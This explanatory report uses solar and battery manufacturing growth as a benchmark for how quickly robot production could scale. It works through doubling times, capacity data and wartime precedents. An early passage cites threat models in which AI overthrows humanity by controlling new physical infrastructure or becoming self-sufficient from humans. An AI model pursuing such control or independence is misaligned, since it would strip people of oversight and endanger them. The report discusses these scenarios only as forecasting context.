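# Solar and battery manufacturing growth as a benchmark for how fast robot production could scale

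## What is being compared when solar and battery factories are used to forecast robots?

Between 2010 and 2025, the world's capacity to make solar cells and lithium-ion batteries, most of it in China, doubled roughly every two to three years. People who forecast the spread of robots use that record as evidence of how fast a physical industry can grow. They want to estimate how many years it would take factories to be making millions of robots once someone had developed one that could do most manual work. Engineers can copy software almost at once, but a factory has to build each robot from motors, gearboxes, sensors and batteries made by other factories.

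Forecasts of robot production depend heavily on the doubling time. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Six doublings would bring that to a million a year. This would take three years if production doubled every six months, as it has lately done from this very small base, but 12 to 18 years at the pace of solar and batteries. The gap is wider for larger targets. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd calculates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 years even if production doubles every year, and 33 years if it doubles every two years.

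Several arguments about AI and physical power depend on which of these figures is more accurate. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, so a faster build-out would bring the danger closer. A faster build-out could also give the leading country a decisive military and economic advantage. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

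Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers a different threshold, when a population of AI systems could survive and grow without any humans. She thinks AI could plausibly reach it within five to ten years. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she says that AI systems would seem to need this self-sufficiency before they could drive humanity extinct. Lee's median guess for when AI will become self-sufficient is 50 years, partly because he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

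An industrial explosion is a hypothesised period in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so that physical production grows very fast. In Binder's account, labour prevents this today, because a company can buy more machines but nobody can manufacture the workers to run them. If machines did all the work, including making machines, their output could go back into new capacity and growth would compound. No single robot would need to copy itself. Forethought describes an array of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and that can reproduce only as a group. Nobody has observed such an economy, so estimates of its speed come from models, such as Binder's calculation that physical output could double about once a year. Forecasters use real industries to check whether such estimates are plausible. Binder's longer series, *The AI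 Industrial Explosion*, does this by comparing his model's robot numbers with those of Denain and Rivière, who use two methods. One uses a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from, which here includes solar and battery manufacturing. The other takes an "inside view", which means working out from factories and components what would limit production.

### Capacity, output, utilisation and stock

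"Solar doubled" can mean at least three things. Nameplate capacity is what a factory or industry could make in a year if it ran as designed. Output is what it actually made that year, and utilisation is output divided by nameplate capacity. Installed stock is the number of units in use, regardless of age. The solar industry also calls the stock of panels on roofs and in fields "installed capacity", which can confuse newcomers. Manufacturing capacity is measured in gigawatts (GW) per year, and the stock in gigawatts.

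One year of solar data is enough to distinguish the four. The figures come from *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (Masson, de l’Epine and colleagues, 2025), the yearly survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA) solar programme.

| Solar modules, world | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity (GW a year) | 1,103 | 1,405 | +27% |
| Output (GW) | 612 | 726 | +19% |
| Utilisation | 56% | 52% | down 4 points |
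| Installed stock at year's end (GW) | 1,659 | 2,260 | +36% |

Capacity grew faster than output because the factories stood idle more of the time. Capacity rose by a factor of 1.27 and utilisation fell to 0.93 of its earlier level, so output rose by a factor of 1.19.

The installed stock grows each year by what people install minus what they retire, so it can keep growing even when output is flat. If installers kept adding 601 GW a year, as they did in 2024, and nobody retired a panel, the stock would double in under four years. If output grows exponentially at a steady rate for long enough, stock and output end up growing at the same rate. Their growth rates differ when output growth speeds up or slows down, and in 2024 growth in module output slowed sharply from 62% the year before.

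Battery output and manufacturing capacity also grew by different amounts. The IEA reports that output rose from 340 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2021 to 660 GWh in 2022, a gain of 320 GWh. Companies added 580 GWh of yearly manufacturing capacity in 2022.

The gap between a factory's planned capacity and its actual output can be far larger for robots. Denain and Rivière cite the American company Agility's RoboFab factory, which has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year but currently makes between 150 and 500. Counting that factory at its target would overstate its output at least twentyfold. Retirements also matter more for robots than for solar panels, which last for decades. Todd's cost estimate assumes a robot that works around the clock for three years. With that lifespan, an industry making a million robots a year would never have more than three million in service.

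### Doubling time

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. If something grows at a constant continuous rate, its doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by that rate. With only a starting value, a final value and the number of years T between them, the formula is

t = T × ln 2 / ln(end/start)

Suppose an industry's capacity grows from 100 to 800 units a year over nine years. The ratio is 8, which is three doublings, and the formula gives 9 × 0.693 / 2.079, or three years per doubling. Doubling every three years is equivalent to growth of 26% a year, and doubling every two years to 41%. The formula uses only the two end points, so it doesn't show whether growth sped up or stalled between them, and a forecaster who starts from an unusually bad year will get a misleadingly short doubling time.

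The formula gives different doubling times for the solar figures above, even though they cover the same industry over the same twelve months: 2.9 years for capacity, 4.1 years for output and 2.2 years for the installed stock.

This matters because writers on robots give doubling times for different things. Forethought means the number of robots in the world, which it estimates took six years to double most recently. Denain and Rivière's six months is the doubling time for yearly production of humanoids only, and Binder's one year is for the output of an entire automated economy. These figures don't contradict each other, but a reader who compares them with "solar doubles every two to three years" is comparing four different quantities.

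### From silicon to module

Solar module (panel) factories are the last stage of production, and they can grow only if the earlier stages grow too. More than 98% of solar cells start from crystalline silicon. Chemical plants purify silicon metal into polysilicon. Producers melt the polysilicon in a quartz crucible and grow it into a large crystal, the ingot, which wire saws slice into wafers little more than a tenth of a millimetre thick. A cell factory turns each wafer into a cell that generates electricity by texturing the surface, diffusing in small amounts of other elements, adding an antireflective film and printing metal contacts, mostly silver, on top. Finally, a module factory connects the cells and seals them behind glass. Each stage has its own nameplate capacity, so a figure for "solar capacity" means little unless it specifies the stage. By Masson and colleagues' count, the world's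 plants at the end of 2024 could make enough polysilicon for 1,625 GW of panels a year, along with 1,395 GW of wafers, 1,427 GW of cells and 1,405 GW of modules.

Another difference is that gigawatts measure power rather than the number of objects made. A watt of solar cell took 5.6 grams of polysilicon in 2015 and about 2 grams in 2024. A polysilicon plant that produced the same tonnage in both years would have supplied about 2.8 times as many gigawatts in 2024, without any new reactors. Some of the growth in solar figures therefore comes from making a better product with the same equipment. Robot forecasters count units, so a robot that does twice the work of last year's model still counts as one robot.

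### From ore to battery pack

Batteries use several minerals, and their supply chain has more branches. *Battery Supply Chain 101* (2025), a guide from the American energy policy group C2ES, begins with mined ore, which refiners smelt and process into chemical intermediates. Other plants turn these into active materials, which hold the lithium when the battery is full or empty. For the cathode, the positive side, manufacturers make precursor compounds and then the finished material, commonly lithium iron phosphate or a mixture containing nickel and cobalt. The anode, the negative side, is mainly graphite, which companies either mine or make by heating petroleum coke to extreme temperatures. C2ES describes how they then reduce the graphite to small particles, sometimes mix in silicon, and coat it onto copper foil. Cell factories combine the two sides with a separator, a thin film that lithium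 ions can cross, and an electrolyte of lithium salts dissolved in organic solvents. Pack makers connect the cells and add cooling and monitoring electronics.

Published figures for battery manufacturing capacity usually cover only the making of cells, so a country can report high capacity while making few of the materials that go into them. According to the IEA, factories in Europe and the United States import most of their battery components, chiefly from China.

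### What the benchmark could show

Forethought gives several reasons to expect robots to multiply quickly at first. One, stated in a single line, is that physical goods in high demand have doubled about every two years before, "including solar panels, smartphones and electric cars". It does not specify whether capacity, output or stock doubled. For solar cells and batteries, the claim at issue is that nameplate capacity doubled every two to three years for about 15 years. Even with the quantity specified, people can use the claim to support three quite different conclusions.

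The most modest conclusion is that a large physical industry can double every few years for more than a decade, and one well-measured case would be enough to establish it. Denain and Rivière draw this kind of conclusion from their own historical cases, which include American fighter planes in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine. But showing that such growth is possible doesn't show how likely it is. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, had the same reservation about Binder's models, which show that an industrial explosion could happen but "say very little about its likelihood".

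A bolder claim is that this growth is typical of any product that enough people want. Two industries are not enough to establish that. It would require comparing solar and batteries with a list of other much-wanted products, chosen without looking at how fast each one grew. Todd makes a similar assumption when he treats growth of 30% a year, a doubling every 2.6 years, as a lower bound for robots because many large companies have sustained it. Cotra did too when she asked Lee whether a clear trend of yearly doubling in capable robots would justify extrapolation, as it does "for solar panels or batteries". Lee agreed that once the scale-up of manufacturing has begun, both it and the fall in cost are very predictable. But he did not accept that the rest would follow, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying at any volume.

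One can also treat the record as a limit. If two industries with eager customers and plenty of capital needed two to three years for each doubling, robot makers should not expect to do better. That limit might well apply to robots if solar companies could not physically have built factories any faster. But if they held back because they doubted they could sell the panels, the record measures the market for panels and is weak evidence of how fast factories can multiply. Growth rates alone cannot settle this. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that they cannot tell from their own cases what would constrain a robot build-out or whether it could go faster still, so they turn to factories and components for the answer. Todd sees no ceiling in the historical record. He guesses that a scale-up assisted by superintelligent AI could run two to ten times faster than anything in the past, which would shorten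 a two-year doubling to between ten weeks and a year.

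## How fast did solar and battery manufacturing capacity grow?

Between 2010 and 2024, the world's capacity to make solar modules grew about fortyfold, from 34.8 GW to 1,405 GW a year, doubling every 2.6 years on average. Annual output grew from 21.4 GW to 726 GW, doubling every 2.75 years on average. Both doubling times fall within the "two to three years" that forecasters quote, but growth was very uneven.

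The figures come from a survey by Masson and colleagues for the IEA's solar programme (IEA PVPS). The survey's series starts in 1993, when factories in the programme's member countries could make just 80 megawatts of modules a year.

| Year | Module capacity, world (GW a year) | Module output, world (GW) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 73% |
| 2007 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 52% |
| 2010 | 34.8 | 21.4 | 61% |
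| 2011 | 52.0 | 36.6 | 70% |
| 2012 | 58.0 | 36.5 | 63% |
| 2013 | 60.5 | 39.9 | 66% |
| 2014 | 67.3 | 46.0 | 68% |
| 2015 | 93.7 | 62.7 | 67% |
| 2017 | 154.9 | 105.1 | 68% |
| 2019 | 219.2 | 140.3 | 64% |
| 2020 | 326.7 | 179.5 | 55% |
| 2021 | 482.7 | 242.4 | 50% |
| 2022 | 716.6 | 378.6 | 53% |
| 2023 | 1,103 | 612 | 56% |
| 2024 | 1,405 | 726 | 52% |

Applying the doubling-time formula to parts of the series gives very different answers.

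| Period | Doubling time, capacity (years) | Doubling time, output (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| 2011–2014 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| 2014–2019 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 2019–2024 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 2010–2024 | 2.6 | 2.75 |

Solar manufacturing capacity doubled about every 16 months from 2004 to 2010, starting from less than 2 GW. Masson and colleagues include Chinese factories only from 2006, so part of the apparent growth comes from adding China to the data. The effect is small, since capacity still doubled about every 17 months from 2007 to 2010.

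Growth then slowed because manufacturers had built more capacity than demand required, and capacity rose by only 29% in the three years after 2011. It picked up again unevenly, growing 39% in 2015, 12% in 2016 and 48% in 2017. The second boom began in 2020, and capacity grew by about half in each of four consecutive years. In 2023, companies added 386 GW, more than all the module factories in the world could make in 2020.

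Installation figures provide a check on the output series. Annual solar installations grew from 112 GW in 2019 (Masson and Kaizuka, 2020, *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2020*) to 601 GW in 2024, doubling every 2.1 years, the same as output. Total installed capacity grew from 623 GW to 2,260 GW over the same period, doubling every 2.7 years.

### China

No single source covers Chinese capacity for the whole period, so this series combines several. Wang (2015), in *PV Industry and Technology Development in China*, gives wafer capacity from 2007 to 2014, and cell and module capacity for 2014. IEA PVPS's *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2013* (2014) gives cell and module totals for 2013, and Lv, Xu and Wang, in *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2015*, give wafer, cell and module capacity for 2015. IEA PVPS's *National Survey Report of PV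 Power Applications in China* (2025) covers 2023, and its growth rates imply the 2022 figures. The 2024 figures are from Masson and colleagues. For 2025, Zhang (2026), in *光伏业“十五五”求变* ("The solar industry seeks change in the 15th five-year plan"), reports totals from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association.

| China (GW a year) | Wafer capacity | Cell capacity | Module capacity | Cell output |
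|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 23 | – | – | – |
| 2013 | 35 | 42 | 42 | 25 |
| 2014 | 50 | 47 | 63 | 33 |
| 2015 | 64 | 53 | 71 | 41 |
| 2022 | 650 | 505 | 552 | 331 |
| 2023 | 954 | 930 | 920 | 591 |
| 2024 | 1,349 | 1,302 | 1,156 | 678 |
| 2025 | over 1,500 | over 1,400 | over 1,100 | – |

Chinese wafer capacity doubled every 2.4 years between 2010 and 2024. Cell capacity doubled every 2.2 years and module capacity every 2.3, but both series start in 2013, during a slump, which makes their growth look a little faster. Measured from 2013, wafer capacity doubled every 2.1 years. Chinese capacity grew much faster over some shorter periods. Wafer capacity doubled about every ten months between 2007 and 2010, and cell capacity rose by 84% in 2023, when it was already above 500 GW.

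China grew faster than the world as a whole partly because it gained share from other countries. It had 30% of the world's wafer capacity in 2007, 70% in 2010 and 97% in 2024. Wafer capacity outside China grew only from 10 GW to 46 GW between 2010 and 2024. China's share of the later stages was smaller, at 91% of cell capacity and 82% of module capacity at the end of 2024. A country that already has nearly all of an industry can't keep gaining share, so the world figures are a better guide to how fast a whole industry can expand. World wafer capacity doubled every 2.6 years on average from 2010 to 2024, the same rate as for modules.

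### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

Growth in solar manufacturing capacity slowed again in 2025, though estimates disagree about which stages slowed. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026), by a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives world totals for each stage at the end of the year. The Chinese association's figures imply a second set of totals, because Zhang reports both China's capacity and its share of world capacity, which was 96.2% for wafers, 91.3% for cells and 80.1% for modules. The implied totals are minimums, since the association gives Chinese capacity only as "over" a round number.

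| World capacity at year's end (GW a year) | Wafers | Cells | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Masson and colleagues | 1,395 | 1,427 | 1,405 |
| 2025, Jäger-Waldau | 1,358 | 1,584 | 1,635 |
| 2025, implied by the Chinese association | 1,560 | 1,530 | 1,370 |

According to Jäger-Waldau's figures, module capacity grew by 16% in 2025 and wafer capacity shrank slightly. According to the association's figures, wafer capacity grew by about 12% that year and module capacity hardly changed. These growth rates are inexact because the 2024 row comes from a third source, but all of them are well below the 26% a year needed to double capacity every three years. Adding Jäger-Waldau's module figure to the earlier series lengthens the doubling time slightly, to 2.7 years for 2010 to 2025.

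The output figures for 2025 also differ. Jäger-Waldau estimates that manufacturers made 878 GW of cells (range 850 to 900 GW), about 15% more than in 2024. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* reports no growth in modules shipped to customers, which the industry roadmap ITRPV counts instead. Both can be right, because some cells go into stock and some modules wait in warehouses. Either 15% or roughly zero is therefore a defensible growth rate for solar output in 2025.

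The trade newspaper CENA (2025) reports that in the first ten months of 2025 Chinese solar module output rose by 13.5% and cell output by 9.8%, while wafer output fell by 6.7%. Full-year wafer output fell by 9.7% to about 680 GW, according to PVTIME's *Large-scale Commercialisation & Global Industrial Transformation of China's PV and ESS Industry*. This was the first annual fall since 2009.

The decline then spread. In the first half of 2026, Chinese factories made 21.9% fewer cells and 35.1% fewer modules than a year before, as TaiyangNews (2026), in *CPIA: China's H1 2026 Solar PV Installations Drop 66% YoY*, reports. Those figures cover China for six months and compare them with an unusually busy half-year, when developers rushed to finish projects before a subsidy deadline. For the world over the whole of 2026, Jäger-Waldau cites expectations that run from no growth to a fall of up to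 16%. At the bottom of that range, output would have doubled every 3.1 years between 2010 and 2026, compared with 2.8 years if the count stops at 2025. (Both figures compare modules in 2010 with cells at the end, so they are approximate.)

### Batteries

Global nameplate capacity for making lithium-ion batteries passed 4 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 4,000 GWh, by the end of 2025. That was roughly 30% more than a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*, a rate that would double capacity every 2.6 years. More than 80% of the capacity is in China, where it grew by just over 25% during the year. In the European Union and the United States, which have 6% to 7% each, it grew by about half. In the rest of the world, it almost doubled.

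Demand grew faster than that for most of the past five years. Electric vehicles sold in 2025 contained 1.2 TWh of batteries, more than seven times the 2020 amount, which is a doubling at least every 1.8 years. Battery deployment across all uses, including grid storage, rose more than sixfold, a doubling at least every 1.9 years. These are yearly amounts, so they are comparable to yearly solar production or installations, not to total installed solar capacity. Growth was faster in the earlier years. In 2025 electric-vehicle battery deployment grew by almost 30%, a doubling every 2.7 years.

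Battery manufacturing capacity doubled about every two years from 2021 to 2025, by a rough estimate based on yearly additions. Companies added 580 GWh of capacity in 2022, according to the IEA, and its 2025 figures imply that they added about 920 GWh that year. If yearly additions rose smoothly in between, by about 17% a year, subtracting them from the 2025 total leaves about 1.6 TWh at the end of 2022 and 1.0 TWh at the end of 2021. Capacity would then have grown by more than half in 2022. The assumption about additions could easily be wrong for 2023 or 2024, but the evidence that growth slowed doesn't depend on it. If capacity had grown by a steady 30% a year, companies would have added only about 420 GWh in 2022, rather than 580 GWh.

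Battery factories also have a lot of spare capacity. The IEA estimates that electric vehicles took more than 70% of the batteries deployed in 2025, which implies that total deployment was at most about 1.7 TWh, little more than 40% of year-end capacity. Deployment differs somewhat from output because some cells are in stock or in transit, and new plants take years to approach their nameplate output. Still, the gap is large enough that a battery series based on capacity could differ considerably from one based on output.

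The *Outlook* makes its long comparisons with 2020, so they test only the last third of the claim that battery capacity doubled every two to three years from 2010 to 2025. Reaching 4 TWh a year in 2025 would require a 2010 capacity of 125 GWh of lithium-ion cells a year if capacity doubled every three years, or about 22 GWh if it doubled every two. The industry was small in 2010. Most cells went into phones and laptops, and Nissan introduced the Leaf, the first electric car to sell more than 100,000, only that year. If capacity in 2010 was below 22 GWh, it doubled faster than every two years on average over the full 15 years.

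### Idle and obsolete factories

Nameplate capacity statistics include idle production lines. World module capacity rose by 49% in 2011, a year in which more than half of China's small and medium-sized module makers had stopped production, according to a survey cited in *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2011* (Xu, Dou and colleagues, 2012). In 2013, the ten largest Chinese cell makers had 16.3 GW of capacity and produced 13.1 GW, or 80% utilisation, according to that year's IEA PVPS survey. Subtracting their figures from the national totals gives 47% utilisation for the remaining companies.

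Capacity figures also include idle plants in some years and not in others. At the end of 2012 China had more than 50 polysilicon companies, with a total capacity of 190,000 tonnes a year. Only eight were operating in the first half of 2013. By the end of that year 16 were running, and the survey puts capacity at 144,000 tonnes, apparently counting only those 16. Wang gives 160,000 tonnes for the same year. Some of the drop therefore comes from a change in what was counted, and an idle plant that later restarts can appear as growth even though nobody has built anything.

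Other lines still run but can no longer compete. Jäger-Waldau warns that a "non-negligible part" of the 2025 totals consists of older lines that handle the wrong wafer sizes or make less efficient cells. Lines can become obsolete quickly. A cell design called PERC fell from about 64% of the market in 2023 to about 20% in 2024, while a newer design called TOPCon rose from 30% to 70%. Zhang reports that TOPCon's share in China was only about 2% in 2021. A PERC line that opened that year may have been out of date within three years unless its owner refitted it, yet it could still appear in the capacity statistics.

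By late 2025, most Chinese solar manufacturers were using between 40% and 70% of their capacity, according to *光伏“反内卷”下的深度调整，谁能在寒冬活下来？* (2025) by the credit-rating agency S&P Ratings (China).

Counting worthless capacity could distort the doubling time only modestly, because overstating the final capacity by a factor of two adds just one doubling. If a third of the 2024 module capacity was worthless and all of the 2010 capacity was good, true capacity grew 27-fold instead of 40-fold. That removes 0.6 of the 5.3 doublings and lengthens the doubling time from 2.6 years to 2.9. If half of the 2024 capacity was worthless, the doubling time is 3.2 years.

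Utilisation can look low partly because of how it is calculated. Masson and colleagues divide a year's output by capacity at the end of the year, but a factory that opens in November can't contribute much to that year's output. Using the average of capacity at the start and end of the year instead raises utilisation in 2010 from 61% to 78%, because capacity grew by more than 70% that year. For 2024 it rises only from 52% to 58%. Measured this way, utilisation fell by about 20 percentage points between 2010 and 2024, rather than nine.

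### Disagreements between sources

Sources can give very different capacity totals for the same year. For 2014, Masson and colleagues put world module capacity at 67 GW, while Wang puts it at 87 GW, including 63 GW in China. Dividing Wang's figure for China by Masson and colleagues' world total would put China's share at 94%, far higher than it is today. Wang and the IEA PVPS survey for 2013 draw on the same industry association but give different figures for Chinese wafer capacity that year. Wang gives 35 GW, while the survey gives 10.3 billion wafers, which is 42 GW at its conversion rate of 4.1 watts each.

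Such differences hardly affect growth rates measured over a decade. Module capacity doubled every 2.3 years from 2014 to 2024 if it started at 67 GW and every 2.5 years if it started at 87 GW. But the same differences can greatly change estimates that cover only a few years. Replacing the last figure in the series with Wang's cuts the doubling time during the 2011 to 2014 stall from eight years to four. For 2025, the sources disagree on whether world wafer capacity rose or fell.

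### Start and end years

The estimated doubling time also depends on the start year, even when the data come from one consistent source. Chinese wafer capacity more than tripled in 2010, so its doubling time is 2.0 years when measured from 2009 to 2024, but 2.4 years when measured from 2010 to 2024.

World module capacity doubled every two to three years in only four of the ten five-year periods between 2010 and 2024. Growth was slower in the four periods that started between 2010 and 2013, when the doubling time was 3.1 to 4.9 years, and faster in the two most recent, when it was 1.9 years. Predictions for the next five years based on the previous five would have been badly wrong more than once. For example, capacity doubled about every 1.2 years in the five years to the end of 2011, but the doubling time over the next five was 4.9 years.

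### Better cells and bigger wafers

A gigawatt of capacity also required a smaller factory in 2024 than in 2010, because each cell produced more power. In 2013, for example, most Chinese cell makers were losing money and few built new lines, but capacity still rose. The IEA PVPS survey for that year attributes the rise mainly to more efficient cells and partly to fewer defective ones.

Counting wafers instead of gigawatts gives a slower growth benchmark, because each wafer came to produce more power. In 2013, a typical Chinese wafer became a cell of about 4.1 watts. By 2023, the most common wafer was a 182-millimetre square, which produced about 7.8 watts in standard test conditions, assuming the 23.4% average efficiency that the later IEA PVPS survey gives for PERC cells. On that basis, China could make 10.3 billion wafers a year in 2013 and about 123 billion in 2023. Its capacity doubled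 every 2.8 years when measured in wafers, compared with every 2.2 years in gigawatts. The true gap may be somewhat wider, because some manufacturers were already using larger wafers and more efficient cells by 2023.

World polysilicon capacity also grew, from 400,000 tonnes in 2014 (Wang) to 3.7 million tonnes at the end of 2025 (Jäger-Waldau), doubling every 3.4 years. Measured in gigawatts of solar cells it could supply, capacity doubled every 2.4 years, because cells came to need less polysilicon per watt. At the 5.6 grams per watt needed in 2015, the 2014 capacity was enough for only about 71 GW. Jäger-Waldau calculates that the 2025 capacity is enough for 1,763 GW.

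Forecasters count robots individually, so the number of solar wafers is a closer comparison for robot production than gigawatts. Gigawatts are the right unit for forecasting electricity because buyers want power.

### Is "every two to three years" a fair summary?

World solar module capacity doubled every 2.7 years from 2010 to 2025 and output doubled every 2.8 years, so the range is fair for solar as an average over the whole period. Idle factories and disagreements between sources don't change these figures much. The lower end of the range, two years, is harder to defend. It fits the boom after 2019, or China while it was taking market share from other countries, but not the world over all 15 years. Measured in physical units, such as wafers or tonnes of silicon, solar manufacturing doubled about every three years.

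The evidence for batteries is more limited than for solar, but it suggests faster growth. Battery deployment doubled in less than two years on average from 2020 to 2025, and manufacturing capacity probably doubled about every two years from 2021. By 2025, growth in both had slowed to a doubling every two and a half to three years.

A forecaster who needs a single number for robot output should probably start with a doubling time of about three years, because that figure measures production rather than capacity, which can sit idle. Treating any such number as a steady rate would be a more serious error than choosing the wrong one. Solar capacity grew by about 50% in its best year and 4% in its worst, 2013, and in 2026 Chinese factories were making fewer modules than the year before.

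## Is a doubling every two to three years fast, and were these industries typical?

Doubling every two to three years is unusually fast for a peacetime industry, and sustaining that pace for 15 years is even more unusual. Some wartime industries grew several times faster, but for a much shorter time. Solar and batteries outgrew other clean-energy industries, so they are a poor guide to how fast an average industry grows.

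### Wartime and emergency production

Denain and Rivière collected six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. They compare the yearly growth multiplier before and after each shock. A multiplier of 2.8 means factories made 2.8 times as much each year as the year before.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
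| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| FPV drones, world, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

Solar module capacity grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year between 2010 and 2024, which would put it at the bottom of this table, next to drones. Capacity increased fortyfold over those 14 years, which would have taken three and a half years at the growth rate of American fighter planes. Solar's average is closer to the rates before the shocks, when fighter production was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year and Soviet tank production by 1.32. Solar capacity grew about as fast as shell production has lately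 only between 2004 and 2010, when the solar industry was small.

The match with drones may be misleading, because wartime production of FPV (first-person-view) drones probably grew much faster than the table suggests. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. Denain and Rivière describe how FPV production rose from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year. At 1.32 times a year, growing from 200,000 to 2 million would take eight years. The multiplier fits drones of all kinds better, since Denain and Rivière estimate that total drone production doubles every 33 months.

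War production grew so quickly partly because governments converted existing factories, such as car plants that switched to making military vehicles. Once governments have converted the available plants, further growth depends on building new ones. Solar companies mostly had to build and equip new factories from the start.

Synthetic rubber is a closer parallel, because the United States had to create that industry from almost nothing. This took four years, even with government money and wartime urgency. If output grew 4.65-fold every year, it rose more than 450-fold in that time. Solar output took 19 years, from 2004 to 2023, to grow more than 450-fold. This is good evidence that a new industry can physically grow faster than solar did, at least while it is small.

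The wartime cases are weaker evidence about how long such growth can last. Production fell sharply as soon as orders stopped, whereas solar manufacturing recovered from its slump after 2011 and its output doubled more than nine times between 2004 and 2024. Going from the 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025 to a billion a year would take 16 doublings, and four years of growth at the fighter-plane rate would provide only six of them.

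Denain and Rivière therefore estimate how much a shock speeds up growth, rather than assuming that robots would grow at wartime rates. They divide the growth multiplier after each shock by the one before it, and conclude that growth speeds up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Rubber is far above that range, and drones are below it at 1.2. The solar boom that began in 2020 was a smaller speed-up than any of these, at 1.15. Capacity grew by a factor of 1.27 a year over the five years before the boom and 1.45 a year over the next five.

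### Peacetime precedents

The choice of past cases can largely determine a forecast. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) addresses much the same problem that robot forecasters face. It examines how fast the world could install electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Only about 600 megawatts existed in 2021, so the paper uses growth rates from other technologies.

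The paper's "conventional" rates come from wind and solar power, which it calls the fastest-growing energy technologies in history. Over seven-year windows between 1995 and 2010, when both were growing fastest, their installed capacity grew by an average of 39% a year worldwide, doubling every 2.1 years. The "unconventional" rates come from 11 cases, including American aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, nuclear power in France, high-speed rail in China, smartphones and internet hosts. Those averaged 126% a year, a doubling every ten months.

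The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations with each set of growth rates, drawing a rate and a starting capacity at random each time. The European Union had a 0.2% chance of reaching its target of 100 GW of electrolysers by 2030 with wind and solar growth rates, and a 49% chance with the unconventional rates.

The 126% average overstates what has happened in peacetime. Apart from COVID-19 vaccinations, which Odenweller and colleagues excluded as an outlier, only American war production grew by more than 100% a year. Smartphones, Chinese railways and the other peacetime cases all took at least a year to double. Most of these figures count the stock in use rather than yearly output, and they describe the early part of each growth curve, before the market begins to fill up. Even so, a peacetime industry that doubles more than once a year appears to be very unusual. Humanoid robot production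 is currently growing that fast, but Denain and Rivière consider the trend probably anomalous, because so few are made and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

### Other clean technologies

The IEA, in *The State of Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2023), compared growth in factory capacity for five technologies that many governments wanted to expand.

| Technology | Growth in manufacturing capacity, 2022 | Doubling time at that rate |
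|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 72% | 1.3 years |
| Solar | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Electrolysers | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Heat pumps | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Wind | about 2% | 35 years |

Batteries and solar grew by an average of 56% a year, the other three industries by 14%, and all five by 30%. At those rates, batteries and solar double every 1.6 years, the other three every 5.4 years, and all five together every 2.6 years. Using only batteries and solar would therefore overstate how fast clean-technology manufacturing grew.

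If forecasters choose solar and batteries because they grew fast, selection bias means the speed of their growth can't show how fast the next industry is likely to grow. Using all five technologies reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the IEA chose technologies that were already important to energy policy. Products that never reached mass production are not on the list. The wartime table has a similar problem. Denain and Rivière looked for shocks that had "forced rapid production ramp-ups", which would exclude any shortage that manufacturers failed to relieve.

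The data cover only one year, and the battery figure may be too high. The IEA's November 2023 update puts capacity at 1,550 GWh at the end of 2022, including 580 GWh added that year, which implies growth of about 60%. The year was also part of a boom. Investment in factories for clean technologies, including electric cars, was nearly $220 billion in 2023 but fell below $200 billion in 2024, and the IEA's *Recent trends* estimates that it fell again in 2025.

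The ranking was much the same a year later. Solar and batteries together received more than 90% of investment in the five industries in both 2022 and 2023, according to the IEA's *Advancing Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2024). Wind and electrolyser manufacturers added more capacity in 2023 than in 2022, while heat-pump manufacturers added less.

Solar's long-run growth of about 30% a year would not have stood out in 2022, when electrolyser capacity, the median of the five, grew by 26%. But solar averaged that rate for 14 years, which is unusual. Wind was one of the two record-setters that Odenweller and colleagues used for 1995 to 2010, but by 2022 its manufacturing capacity was hardly growing. In mid-2023, by the IEA's count, newly announced factories for onshore wind components only slightly outweighed cancelled ones.

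### Why fast growth slows

Researchers usually describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. The amount in use, C, grows according to

dC/dt = k × C × (1 − C/L)

where L is the ceiling, the most that people will ever use, and k is the growth rate at the very beginning. While C is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When C reaches half of L, the growth rate has fallen to half of k. This is the inflection point, where yearly additions peak. The amount in use continues to rise after that, but more slowly, so manufacturers sell fewer units each year unless customers also need replacements.

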